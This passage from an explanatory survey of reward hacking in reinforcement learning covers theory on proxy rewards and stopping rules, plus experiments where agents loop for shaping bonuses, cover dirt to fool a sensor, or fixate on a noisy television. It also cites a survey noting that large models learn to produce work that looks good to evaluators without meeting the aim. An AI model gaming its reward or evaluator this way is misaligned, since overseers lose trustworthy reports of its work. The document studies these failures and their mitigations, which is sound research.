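The definition is strict because a single reversal anywhere is enough, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. It therefore counts reversals that hardly matter. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change, which would earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but it won't discover how by accident. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem shows that harm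 is possible under almost any imperfect proxy, but not how likely or how large that harm is.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what designers worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the example with three answers, the base policy is the starting model, which has an average acceptability of 0.743. By this definition, hacking begins when acceptability drops below 0.743, at a strength of about k = 120, well after it has started to fall.

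### Why the true reward rises first

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied the path that training takes through the possible policies. A policy's coordinates are counts of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits given less weight according to the discount factor. The return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state.

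In these coordinates, the possible policies form a *polytope*, a flat-faced solid that can have many dimensions. Its corners are policies that always choose the same action in a given state. Each reward corresponds to a direction, and a policy's return increases as its point moves in that direction. The angle between two rewards, measured within the polytope's own dimensions, is zero exactly when they rank all policies identically.

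A two-dimensional slice of the polytope, with made-up numbers, shows what happens. A robot can clean up to 10 rooms and polish floors up to 20 times. The proxy gives 1 for each room cleaned and 1 for each polishing. The owner values a clean room at 1 but loses 0.2 from each polishing because of the noise. Starting from nothing, the fastest way to increase the proxy is to do more of both jobs at the same rate. When the robot has cleaned all 10 rooms and polished 10 times, the proxy reward is 20 and the true reward is 8. The path has now hit a face of the polytope because there are no more rooms to clean, so the robot can only increase the proxy by polishing. After 20 polishings, the proxy reward is 30 and the true reward has dropped to 6.

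In general, if the angle between the rewards is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the polytope, the true reward rises at first. When the training path hits a face, it turns to follow that face, and the new direction may raise the proxy but lower the true reward. This can happen only if the angle between the rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face. In the example, these angles are 56 and 45 degrees. If the owner instead gained 0.2 from each polishing, the angle between the rewards would be 34 degrees and the true reward would keep rising.

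Paths usually hit many faces. After each turn, the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance and the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular shrinks, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as training continues. This analysis assumes finite sets of states and actions and a path that always climbs the proxy as steeply as possible. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow such a path only roughly.

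"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" also measures how often optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. The experiments used grids, a cliff-edge task, tree-shaped tasks and randomly generated environments. The true reward was drawn at random, and proxies of varying accuracy were made by blending it with a second random reward. This rise and fall occurred in 19.3% of the experiments, so the effect doesn't need a specially constructed example. However, that figure is a poor guide to how often the rewards people design will fail, because people don't choose rewards at random.

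### Stopping before the fall

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy R₁ and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert$$

The left-hand side is the gain in proxy return on the next stretch, divided by the distance between the two policies' coordinates η. On the right, ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's direction within the polytope, which is the largest gain per unit of distance any move could bring. When the left-hand side falls below the right-hand side, the return under some true reward within the angle θ of the proxy would fall on the next stretch.

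In the cleaning example, the first stretch gains about 1.41 per unit of distance and the second gains 1. With θ set to 57 degrees, the threshold is about 1.19, so training stops at the end of the first stretch, when the robot runs out of rooms. This is the best point on the path. A designer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 40 degrees would get a threshold of 0.91 and continue training while the true reward fell.

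The rule is cautious because it guards against a fall in any true reward within the angle. If the owner valued polishing as much as cleaning, stopping at the same point would give a true reward of 20, when 30 was available. In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The median loss varied even more, and was about 0.1% in the random environments and over 40% in the cliff task.

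The guarantee fails if the bound θ is too small, and the final policy can then be as bad as one trained without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from occasional expensive evaluations of the true reward, such as expert judgements. The rule also needs the policies' coordinates, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

### When promising states count as achievements

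The errors discussed so far could go in any direction, but one common way of learning a reward from people's choices produces errors in a predictable direction. People choose things partly for what they lead to. Somebody who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables or may want to be healthy, and a learning algorithm has to distinguish these motives. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied learned rewards that wrongly combine the *reward* of a state, which is what it is worth in itself, with its *value*, which includes what it is likely to lead to.

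In one model of how reward gets confused with value, a person compares two short clips of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each clip and the value of the state where it ends. The standard learning method assumes that the person considered only the rewards. If both clips start in the same state and last one step, the shared start cancels out, and the choice depends on the values of the two final states. The learner then mistakes this difference in value for a difference in reward. If people know the correct values, and there is unlimited data of this kind linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value.

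Including even a small amount of value in the training reward can make the optimal policy perform badly on the true reward. Marklund and colleagues show this with three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental state with reward −1 and a goal state with a large reward M. An agent trying to leave the common state reaches the instrumental state with a small probability ε at each step. From there it can either stay or move to the goal, which sends it back to the common state. They prove that if the training reward contains at least some fixed share of value, then for large enough M and small enough ε, the policy that maximises the training reward is to stay in the instrumental state forever. The average true reward of this policy is −1, the lowest possible.

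The example uses average reward per step. A similar calculation with discounting, which is new and not taken from the paper, gives a simple threshold. Put an agent one step from a goal worth 100, so that the value of its state is 100. Let the training reward include a fraction e of the state's value at every step the agent spends there, on top of the true reward. Finishing now earns 100 + 100e. Waiting forever earns 100e/(1 − γ). Waiting is better when

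$$\frac{e}{1-\gamma} > 1 + e, \quad\text{or}\quad e > \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.99 the threshold is about 1%. Increasing the reward for finishing doesn't help, because it increases the reward for waiting by the same proportion.

The same calculation for the three-state example, with M very large, gives a threshold of ε(1 + 2ε)/(1 − ε²) for the ratio of value to reward in the mixture. The two results nearly agree when ε = 1 − γ.

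| 1 − γ, or ε | Threshold with discounting | Threshold in the three-state example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| 0.01 | 1.01% | 1.02% |
| 0.001 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the problem with a proxy that is correct everywhere except in the instrumental state, where it gives M/20 per step. Completing the circuit earns about 1.05M but takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average. Staying in the instrumental state is therefore better only if ε is below 1/19, so that the agent spends more than 19 steps on average in the common state. In the discounted version, a leak of 5% makes staying better once γ exceeds about 0.952, a horizon of about 21 steps.

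State values are harmless as potentials because the shaping reward adds a state's value when the agent enters it and subtracts that value when the agent leaves. A learned reward that includes the state's value adds it at every step without subtracting it later. The agent can then keep accumulating reward by waiting in a state with positive value, which forms a positive-reward cycle of one state.

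The three-state theorem applies only to that example, but Marklund and colleagues identify two features that should make other tasks vulnerable to the same failure. The agent cannot often revisit high-reward states, but it can freely revisit states that have high value and little reward of their own. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high there because climbing the ladder was useful, and completing the level would have ended the game and any further reward. Their definition requires the learned reward to be an exact mixture of reward and value, which they note is unlikely in practice.

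### Too many outcomes to rank

The harm in these examples depends on a specific mistake, which a designer could correct after seeing it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much a designer would have to specify in advance to prevent all such mistakes. It considers rewards that depend only on outcomes and an agent that knows its environment well enough to find the best policy for the proxy.

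Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two agents that know nothing about the true reward. The first also knows nothing about the environment and follows the best policy possible without that information. It achieves little, but it also lacks the skill to cause much damage. The second knows the environment and skilfully maximises a reward unrelated to the true one. Marklund and colleagues assume that the second agent does much worse because it rearranges the world for an arbitrary purpose. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† set between the two agents' performance levels.

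Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the proxy r̂ must contain about the true reward r* if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, q\big)$$

The first factor reflects the designer's ignorance of which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. A capable agent could bring about each outcome with some probability, averaged over possible environments, and p_att is the highest of these probabilities. If p_att is one in a million, naming one safe outcome is of little use, and the proxy has to identify roughly a million. The second factor is the KL divergence between two coin tosses whose probabilities of heads are V† and q, where q is the average performance of the skilful agent with the unrelated reward, plus half the standard deviation of that performance. This factor grows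 as safe outcomes become rarer.

The bound depends heavily on the numbers chosen. With V† = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the second factor is about 4 bits. If no outcome has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being reachable, the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not prohibitive. For a coding agent, whose outcomes are long records of prompts, data and program logs, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that a plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. These are informal estimates that do not follow from the theorem.

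The first theorem relies most on the assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the reward of one outcome gives no information about any other. Real reward models do generalise between outcomes. A second theorem therefore groups outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound then depends on the chance of reaching a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound can remain just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together.

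That argument depends on how strongly the reachability of different outcomes is correlated. A cell might contain 1,000 outcomes, each reachable with probability 1/1,000. If they are all reachable or all unreachable together, the chance of reaching the cell is still 1/1,000, and the first factor is 1,000. If their chances are independent, the agent can reach at least one of them with probability 0.63, and the factor falls to about 1.6. The theorem also assumes that which outcomes are reachable carries no information about which are good, and that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy during use as one way to avoid the bound.

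Another way is to limit the optimisation. For any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy and strength of optimisation provably let the agent do better than the best ignorant policy. Here, as in the table of three answers, a KL penalty keeps the agent close to its starting behaviour. The result requires that some of the ignorant policies that look equally good are better than others. It gives no way to find a suitable proxy and strength. The stopping rule from the polytope identifies a stopping point, but it needs a bound on the proxy's error.

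## Experiments with rewards written or given by people

Theory can identify the policy that a reward favours, but it doesn't predict whether an agent will find that policy or how the agent will behave while it learns. Experimenters study these questions by training many agents that differ only in their reward.

### One task, several rewards

Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran such an experiment in MiniGrid, a library of small grid-world tasks. They trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of reward, task and field of view, and kept the learning algorithm and its settings fixed. They committed to the main conditions and statistical tests before the runs, but recorded the plan in their own code repository rather than an independent registry.

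The agent starts in one corner of a 9 × 9 grid and has 324 steps to reach the opposite corner. A line with a single opening crosses the grid, and its position changes every episode. The line is a wall in one task and lava in the other, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The agent has no memory and sees only a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, reduced according to the time taken.

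Some agents trained on this true reward alone, and others also received one of three additions. Two were potential-based. The straight-line potential is minus the direct distance to the goal, and the shortest-path potential is minus the length of the shortest route around obstacles. Both potentials equal −1 at the start. The third addition was the flawed bonus from the first section, which gives a reward for moving toward the goal but no penalty for moving away. The table shows the success rate averaged over all of training.

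| Training reward | Wall, wide view | Wall, narrow view | Lava, wide view | Lava, narrow view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward only | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| With straight-line potential | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| With shortest-path potential | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| With one-way bonus | 0.00 | not run | 0.00 | not run |

The one-way bonus, with which all 20 agents failed, creates positive cycles. In the smallest one, between two neighbouring squares, the agent steps forward, turns twice, steps back and turns twice, which makes six actions. One of the two steps brings it closer to the goal and pays at most 0.118. With γ = 0.99, repeating this forever is worth

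$$\frac{0.118}{1 - 0.99^6} \approx 2.0$$

A direct walk earns about 1.8 from the goal and its bonuses together. (This figure and the 6.4 and 3.3 below are calculated here from the study's settings.) Shuttling between two squares earns only slightly more after discounting, but the agents found better loops. Shuttling for 324 steps collects about 6.4 before discounting, whereas the episodes that timed out collected 11.0 to 11.5. The agents must have walked longer laps, which waste fewer actions on turning. If the bonuses came in evenly, those laps were worth about 3.3 after discounting. The training reward therefore favoured looping by a wide margin, which is cause 1.

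### Safe shaping that helped, and safe shaping that hurt

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential raised average success from 0.56 to 0.84 with the wide view and from 0.44 to 0.79 with the narrow one. The first gain is borderline (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the second is firmer (p = 0.007). Agents without shaping mostly failed because they never found the opening, and the shortest path leads through it. The straight-line potential often pulls the agent up against the line of lava. With the wide view, 23% of final episodes under that potential timed out before crossing, compared with 6% under the shortest-path potential.

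Part of the gain may come from extra information about the layout, because Khabibullaev and Dandekar computed the shortest path used in the reward from a full map that the agent never saw. They did not test how much of the gain this explains.

Even a valid potential can slow an agent's learning. On the wall task with the narrow view, the straight-line potential cut average success from 0.94 to 0.82 (p = 0.002). The best policy was practically the same with or without the potential, so the drop is a learning problem (cause 2).

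The straight-line potential also led agents into the lava. During the first 500,000 training steps, 53% of episodes with the wide view ended there, against 22% under the true reward alone and 29% under the shortest-path potential. The rule that a final state must have a potential of zero helps explain this. An agent halfway to the goal has a potential of −0.5, so stepping into lava raises its potential to zero and gives it a shaping reward of 0.5 at once. The best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. An agent that walks on to the goal receives the same discounted total in smaller amounts, plus the true reward, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent that has not yet found the goal has no experience of that larger total.

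Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the potential of squares next to the lava by a further 0.118. This made no detectable difference to success, and 56% of early episodes still ended in lava. A possible reason is that, under their formula, a lower potential beside the lava makes the final jump to zero larger, so the fatal step in the example would give a reward of 0.62 instead of 0.5. The adjustment also penalises the squares around the opening, which the agent has to use.

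The three runs that got stuck in loops despite potential-based shaping used the shortest-path potential on the wall task with the narrow view. All ten agents trained in that setting on the true reward alone succeeded. Under this potential, an agent standing still at the starting distance receives a shaping reward of 0.01 per step. These rewards cancel out in the discounted total, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the agents were learning from them anyway. They added 1 to the potential of every non-final state, which made the shaping reward for standing still negative. Two of ten agents still failed, and loops were about as common as before.

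The shift also deducted about 0.92 from the reward for the last step into the goal, where the true reward was about 0.96, so the agent received almost nothing when it succeeded. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten runs still had success rates below 5%. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other explanations for the loops, but tested neither. The part of the program that estimates future reward may be unable to track the potential from such a narrow view, or the automatic rescaling of rewards may interfere. The loops belong under cause 2, though their mechanism is unknown.

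The experiment produced no clear example of the other two causes. The agents with a one-way bonus were never successful, so they don't show the decline after success that marks over-optimisation. Every agent still received the true reward, so no proxy had to replace it.

### Rewards written by practitioners

Khabibullaev and Dandekar included the one-way bonus as a control, knowing that it could create loops. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested whether people with experience of reinforcement learning write faulty rewards by accident. They recruited 30 such people, mostly doctoral students, and gave each an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another.

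The agent's goal is to be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Participants set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. 97% of them wrote a shaped reward, although they could have entered the true reward, which is 1 when the agent is fed and 0 otherwise, and any of the available algorithms could have learned from it.

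Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task for at least some placements of the food and water. Most of the faults appeared only when the food and water were in opposite corners, so a designer who tested only adjacent corners would have missed them. When they were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid.

One participant chose rewards of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, because each drink earns 0.3 and a trip to the food risks becoming thirsty on the way. This creates a positive cycle within one square, even though the values look reasonable as a ranking of how pleasant each state is. Another participant warned aloud against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, yet chose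 a reward function that gave 0.5 for it.

Booth and colleagues attribute these errors to participants' habit of judging each state separately. In the transcripts, 83% of participants reasoned this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

They also tested whether a reward that works with one learner works with another. They trained a Q-learning agent on each of 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agent stayed fed, then repeated this with the discount factor lowered from 0.99 to 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order. One reward kept the agent fed for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but only 13,000 at 0.99. Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting* a reward to an algorithm.

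The study of practitioners reports overfitting for 15 (68%) of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final one was valid on the easy layout. Each of the 15 had passed over a reward that did better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. However, a difference of only 20,000 steps out of a million was enough to count, and the test ignored which algorithm the participant had chosen. The result shows that rewards transfer poorly between algorithms, but it doesn't show that these people chose badly for the algorithms they were using.

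Later experiments support part of this finding. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's two potentials leave the best policy practically unchanged, yet average success on the lava task with the wide view differed by 0.39 between them. The experiment used a single algorithm, so it did not test transfer, but it does show that learning can depend strongly on the form of a reward even when the best policy hardly changes.

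### Praise from a human trainer

A person can also give rewards live, by watching the agent and pressing a button. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015) studied how a trainer's praise can create positive cycles. According to Booth and colleagues, Knox and Stone found that non-experts are as short-sighted as the practitioners and judge the agent's immediate behaviour.

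A small calculation, which is not from either paper, shows how the cycles arise. A trainer gives the robot in the corridor 1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step away. The robot is one step from the door, and going through it ends the episode. Finishing therefore earns 1 and nothing more. Stepping back and forth forever earns

$$\frac{-0.5 + \gamma}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

At γ = 0.99 this is about 25, so the robot paces in front of the door. At γ = 0.5 it is 0, and the robot goes through. The behavior changes at γ ≈ 0.82. The trainer intended each reward as a judgment of one step, and an agent with a low γ treats it roughly that way. An agent with a high γ also counts the praise it can collect later, which ends when it reaches the goal.

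### Rewards written by language models

Designers can now ask a language model to write the reward as code. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested this on 13 tasks, nine of them in MiniGrid, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In one task, DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One of the rewards generated for it gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task about 5% of the time. At γ = 0.99, an agent that moved forward at every step would receive 2.0 from this bonus after discounting, while MiniGrid gives at most 1 for reaching the goal.

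Wang and colleagues call this *reward flooding*. The other common fault was misreading the task's interface, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions.

The language model could then revise its reward up to three times. Before each revision, a short training run of 500 episodes produced a success rate, an average reward and automatic warnings. For example, a high average reward with a success rate below 20% triggered a warning of possible reward hacking. The table gives success rates over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten runs.

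| Task | No shaping | Language model, one attempt | Language model, revised | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The added rewards helped on tasks where agents almost never succeeded without them. On LavaGap and FourRooms, where plain training sometimes worked, every kind of shaping had a lower average than no shaping.

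It is less clear that the revisions caused the gains, because the prompts for revision also listed common mistakes and the one-attempt prompt did not. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter comparison in which both versions received the same list and a full description of the interface. They tried three language models on two tasks, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction. With Claude Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, success rose from 84.2% to 99.9%, but six of the ten pairs of runs were ties. Much of the original gain seems to come from warning the model about known mistakes.

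The automatic warning can also be wrong. A high training reward with little success could mean either that the reward favours the wrong policy (cause 1) or that the agent has learned the early steps of the task and needs more time. When Wang and colleagues removed the warning in a small test with three runs, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%. They concluded that the warning had raised false alarms and prompted harmful revisions. On simulated running tasks, which have no definition of success, the measured success rate was always zero, so the warning appeared after every trial. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

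On DoorKey, an agent's success depended far more on the generated reward than on the random seed. Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five generated rewards and five seeds. The choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, with an interval of 66% to 100%. A designer whose agent stalls on a task like this will probably gain more from trying another reward than from repeating the run with a new seed.

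### A cleaning robot and its sensor

A proxy can also replace the true reward altogether, as the practitioners' four numbers did. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, studied a proxy that comes from a sensor. A robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The designer wants the dirt in the bin, but the sensor that supplies the reward counts only squares that don't look dirty. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, one patch at a time, or cover it with a rug.

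Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The one that covered everything had an average final sensor score of 24.0 and delivered nothing. The one that did the task as intended averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 patches on average. The scores are almost equal, so the reward is close to cause 3, a proxy with no further information about the task. Discounting probably moves it towards cause 1, since covering takes less time than carrying. An agent trained on the sensor for 500 episodes delivered none of the four patches and covered two.

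Osei then trained an agent with a penalty of 2 for each patch it covered and for ending an episode with dirt still in hand. It covered no patches and delivered two. But this agent also trained for 800 episodes and took half of each training batch from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations and performance fell back towards that of the first agent, so the demonstrations seem to have mattered. Osei does not report testing the penalty without them.

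Osei proves that in this grid the rise in the sensor score always equals the number of patches delivered plus the number of penalties. The penalty therefore measures the gap between proxy and true reward exactly, but only because the designer already knew every way to fool the sensor. Osei mistakenly writes that the second agent abandoned no patches. Its sensor score rose by 3 with two deliveries and no covering, so by the same equation it must have ended the episode carrying a patch. The experiment used one agent per condition and a single layout, so it illustrates such failures but does not measure how often they occur.

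### Reweighting or repairing a faulty reward

A designer may suspect that a bonus is flawed but still partly useful. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that learns how much weight to give the bonus. An inner process trains the agent on a mixture of the bonus and the true reward, and an outer process adjusts the mixture to increase the true reward the agent earns.

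Reweighting can correct the robot that earned 0.1 for each step towards the door. Shuttling beats walking through the door only while the bonus is above about 0.022, so any weight below 22% restores the right policy. But the outer process needs some true reward to work from. If the robot has never reached the door, changing the weight makes no visible difference to the true reward.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) instead corrects the reward step by step. The method trains an agent on the flawed reward, then asks a person to choose the better episode in pairs, with one episode from this agent and one from a reference policy, which can be crude. A neural network then learns a correction to add to the original reward, the agent trains again, and the cycle repeats.

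More than one correction can fit the same comparison. If the person prefers a walk through the door to endless shuttling, the program could raise the reward for the walk or lower it for the shuttling. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering it, because they expect most faulty rewards to be too high somewhere. Where the original reward already ranks a pair correctly, their method is designed to leave it unchanged. For the shuttling robot, subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each backward step would be enough. This would cut the value of shuttling from 5.03 to about 0.05 without changing the value of the direct walk.

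They tested the method on four problems that Pan and colleagues had used in 2022 to study reward hacking, each with a plausible but faulty proxy:

- A traffic controller maximises average speed, and its self-driving cars block the on-ramp so that no one else can merge.
- A lockdown planner has no term for political cost and keeps restrictions high when few people are infected.
- An insulin controller saves money at the expense of the patient's health.
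- A gardening robot stands in a spot from which all the tomatoes look watered.

In all four problems, the repaired reward led to better policies than the reference policy. In every problem except traffic, the method also did significantly better at some stage of training than every rival, including learning a reward from comparisons alone and keeping the agent close to the reference policy. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained agents on the repaired reward for longer, results held steady or improved in the traffic and lockdown problems. In the insulin problem they eventually got worse, as in over-optimisation (cause 4), so the repair had only delayed the failure there.

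These results come from three runs per condition and from simulated judgements, which a program generated from the true reward with some added noise. Real people would find the judgements harder to make, because the method compares whole episodes and one insulin episode lasts 5,760 steps. The accompanying proof that the repaired policy is at least as good as the reference assumes noiseless judgements of a different kind from those in the experiments.

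### What small environments cannot show

Pan and colleagues mainly studied what happens as agents become more capable. They varied the size of the agent's network, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of its training. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than weaker ones. In some cases, agents beyond a certain capability switched abruptly to different behaviour, and the true reward dropped sharply. The grid experiments kept the agent's capability roughly constant, so they could not have detected such a threshold. A reward that is safe for a small agent may fail with a larger one that can find a loop or an exploit the small one missed.

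Small environments also make failure easy to see, because the experimenter can compute the true reward exactly and an agent that walks in circles scores zero. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that large models seldom collapse on a task in this way. Instead, they learn to produce work that looks good to the evaluator without meeting the underlying aim. In such cases, training may have corrupted the success rate itself, and a designer who relies on it would see steady progress.

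## Experiments with curiosity and other internal rewards

A person who writes a reward has to decide what counts as progress on the task. An intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, doesn't require that decision. The same formula can be used in any environment, but it contains no information about the task. Whether the agent still finishes the task depends largely on how the designer balances the intrinsic reward against the task reward.

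### How an agent computes novelty

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes three ways to encourage exploration. A *count-based* bonus shrinks each time the agent returns to a state. A *prediction-error* bonus grows with the agent's error in predicting what happens next. An *optimism-based* method starts with high estimates of every action's value instead of adding a separate bonus, so the agent tries each action until its estimate falls. Wiewiora's high starting values work this way.

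How quickly a count-based bonus fades depends on its formula. A bonus of λ/n on the nth visit, where λ is a fixed weight, falls to 1% of its first value by the hundredth visit, while a bonus of λ/√n falls only to 10%.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used prediction error. One network turns each image the agent sees into a list of features φ. A second network, f, predicts the next features from the current image and the agent's action. The reward is the squared error:

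$$r_I = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

As the second network learns a room, its errors there shrink and the agent stops earning curiosity reward for visiting. *Random network distillation* (RND) is a variant in which one network learns to copy the output of another network with fixed random weights. The learning network's errors are large for images unlike those it has trained on.

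Most methods add the two rewards and train on r_E + λr_I, where r_E is the true reward and r_I the internal one.

### When waiting pays more than finishing

Suppose the robot is one step from its door, reaching the door gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.99. The robot can instead stand still and receive a constant bonus λ at every step. Waiting forever then has a discounted return of λ/(1 − γ), or 100λ, which is more than the reward for finishing whenever λ is above 0.01.

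Now let the bonus fade to λ/n on the nth visit to a square. After n visits, waiting one more step earns λ/(n + 1) and delays the door by a step, which costs 1 − γ. Waiting therefore pays as long as

$$\frac{\lambda}{n+1} > 1-\gamma$$

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) derives such a condition for several steps of waiting. The table shows this condition applied to the robot on its first visit to the square.

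| Weight λ | Best policy with a constant bonus | Steps of waiting with a fading bonus | True reward with a fading bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Finish | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.015 | Wait forever | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | Wait forever | 3 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | Wait forever | 48 | 0.62 |

Fading makes the delay finite, but it can still be long if there is a lot to explore. With λ = 0.05, a detour through 100 unvisited squares before finishing is worth about 3.5, though its true reward is only about 0.37. Finishing at once is worth 1.

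The timing of count restarts also matters. In the experiments by Forbes and colleagues, the counts restart with every episode, so the delay remains the best policy however long training lasts. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2022), in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, keep counting throughout training and use a bonus close to λ/√n. Waiting on a square then stops being worthwhile after about 25 visits with λ = 0.05, or about 2,500 with λ = 0.5.

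Designers accept these risks because a bonus can greatly shorten the search for reward. Devidze and colleagues proved this for a simplified learner on a chain of states with a reward only at the right-hand end. If the chain has 20 states to the right of the start and 40 to the left, their formulas give an expected learning time of at least 524,288 steps without a bonus and 1,240 steps with one. Learning an extra reward from the true reward, without a bonus, doesn't reduce the first figure, because the agent has nothing to learn from until it first reaches the goal.

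### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues first trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used the game score only for evaluation. The curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on which features they used. In Breakout, for example, hitting more bricks creates less predictable patterns, so an agent that maximises prediction error also scores points. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity raised scores because game designers build games in which exploring and scoring go together. But in a few games, such as Atlantis, the curious agent scored lower than a randomly acting one.

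Burda and colleagues then built a case in which curiosity and the task conflict. The agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms and received a reward of 1 only at the end. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers next added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel.

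A network cannot learn to predict a randomly chosen channel. Suppose there are ten equally likely channels and the internal reward is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the channel that appeared. Even if the network predicts as well as possible, the agent earns ln 10, or about 2.3, at every switch. With γ = 0.99, switching forever is worth about 230λ, which exceeds a goal reward of 1 once λ is above 0.0043. The squared error in the experiment has the same flaw, because the best single prediction is an average of the channels, which is nearly always wrong.

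The television slowed learning drastically, but in long runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. Later papers tend to state the result more strongly. Devidze and colleagues, for instance, write that such noise "would attract the agent's attention forever". The runs that recovered fit slow learning (cause 2) better than a reward that permanently favours the television (cause 1). Burda and colleagues also designed the experiment to demonstrate the effect, which they had not seen in their games. But they warn that a predictor too weak to learn a regular environment would cause the same problem as true randomness.

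An internal reward can hinder learning even when the agent can earn only a limited amount of it. Metoyer's agents, for example, could earn only limited reward from their artificial needs, yet they rarely solved the task once they could reset those needs. Capping the internal reward can make solving the task more rewarding than the alternative, but it doesn't ensure that the agent learns to solve it.

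### Did exploration bonuses help on Atari?

Stadie (2015) reported in *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* that a prediction-error bonus gave the most consistent improvement across a range of difficult Atari games.

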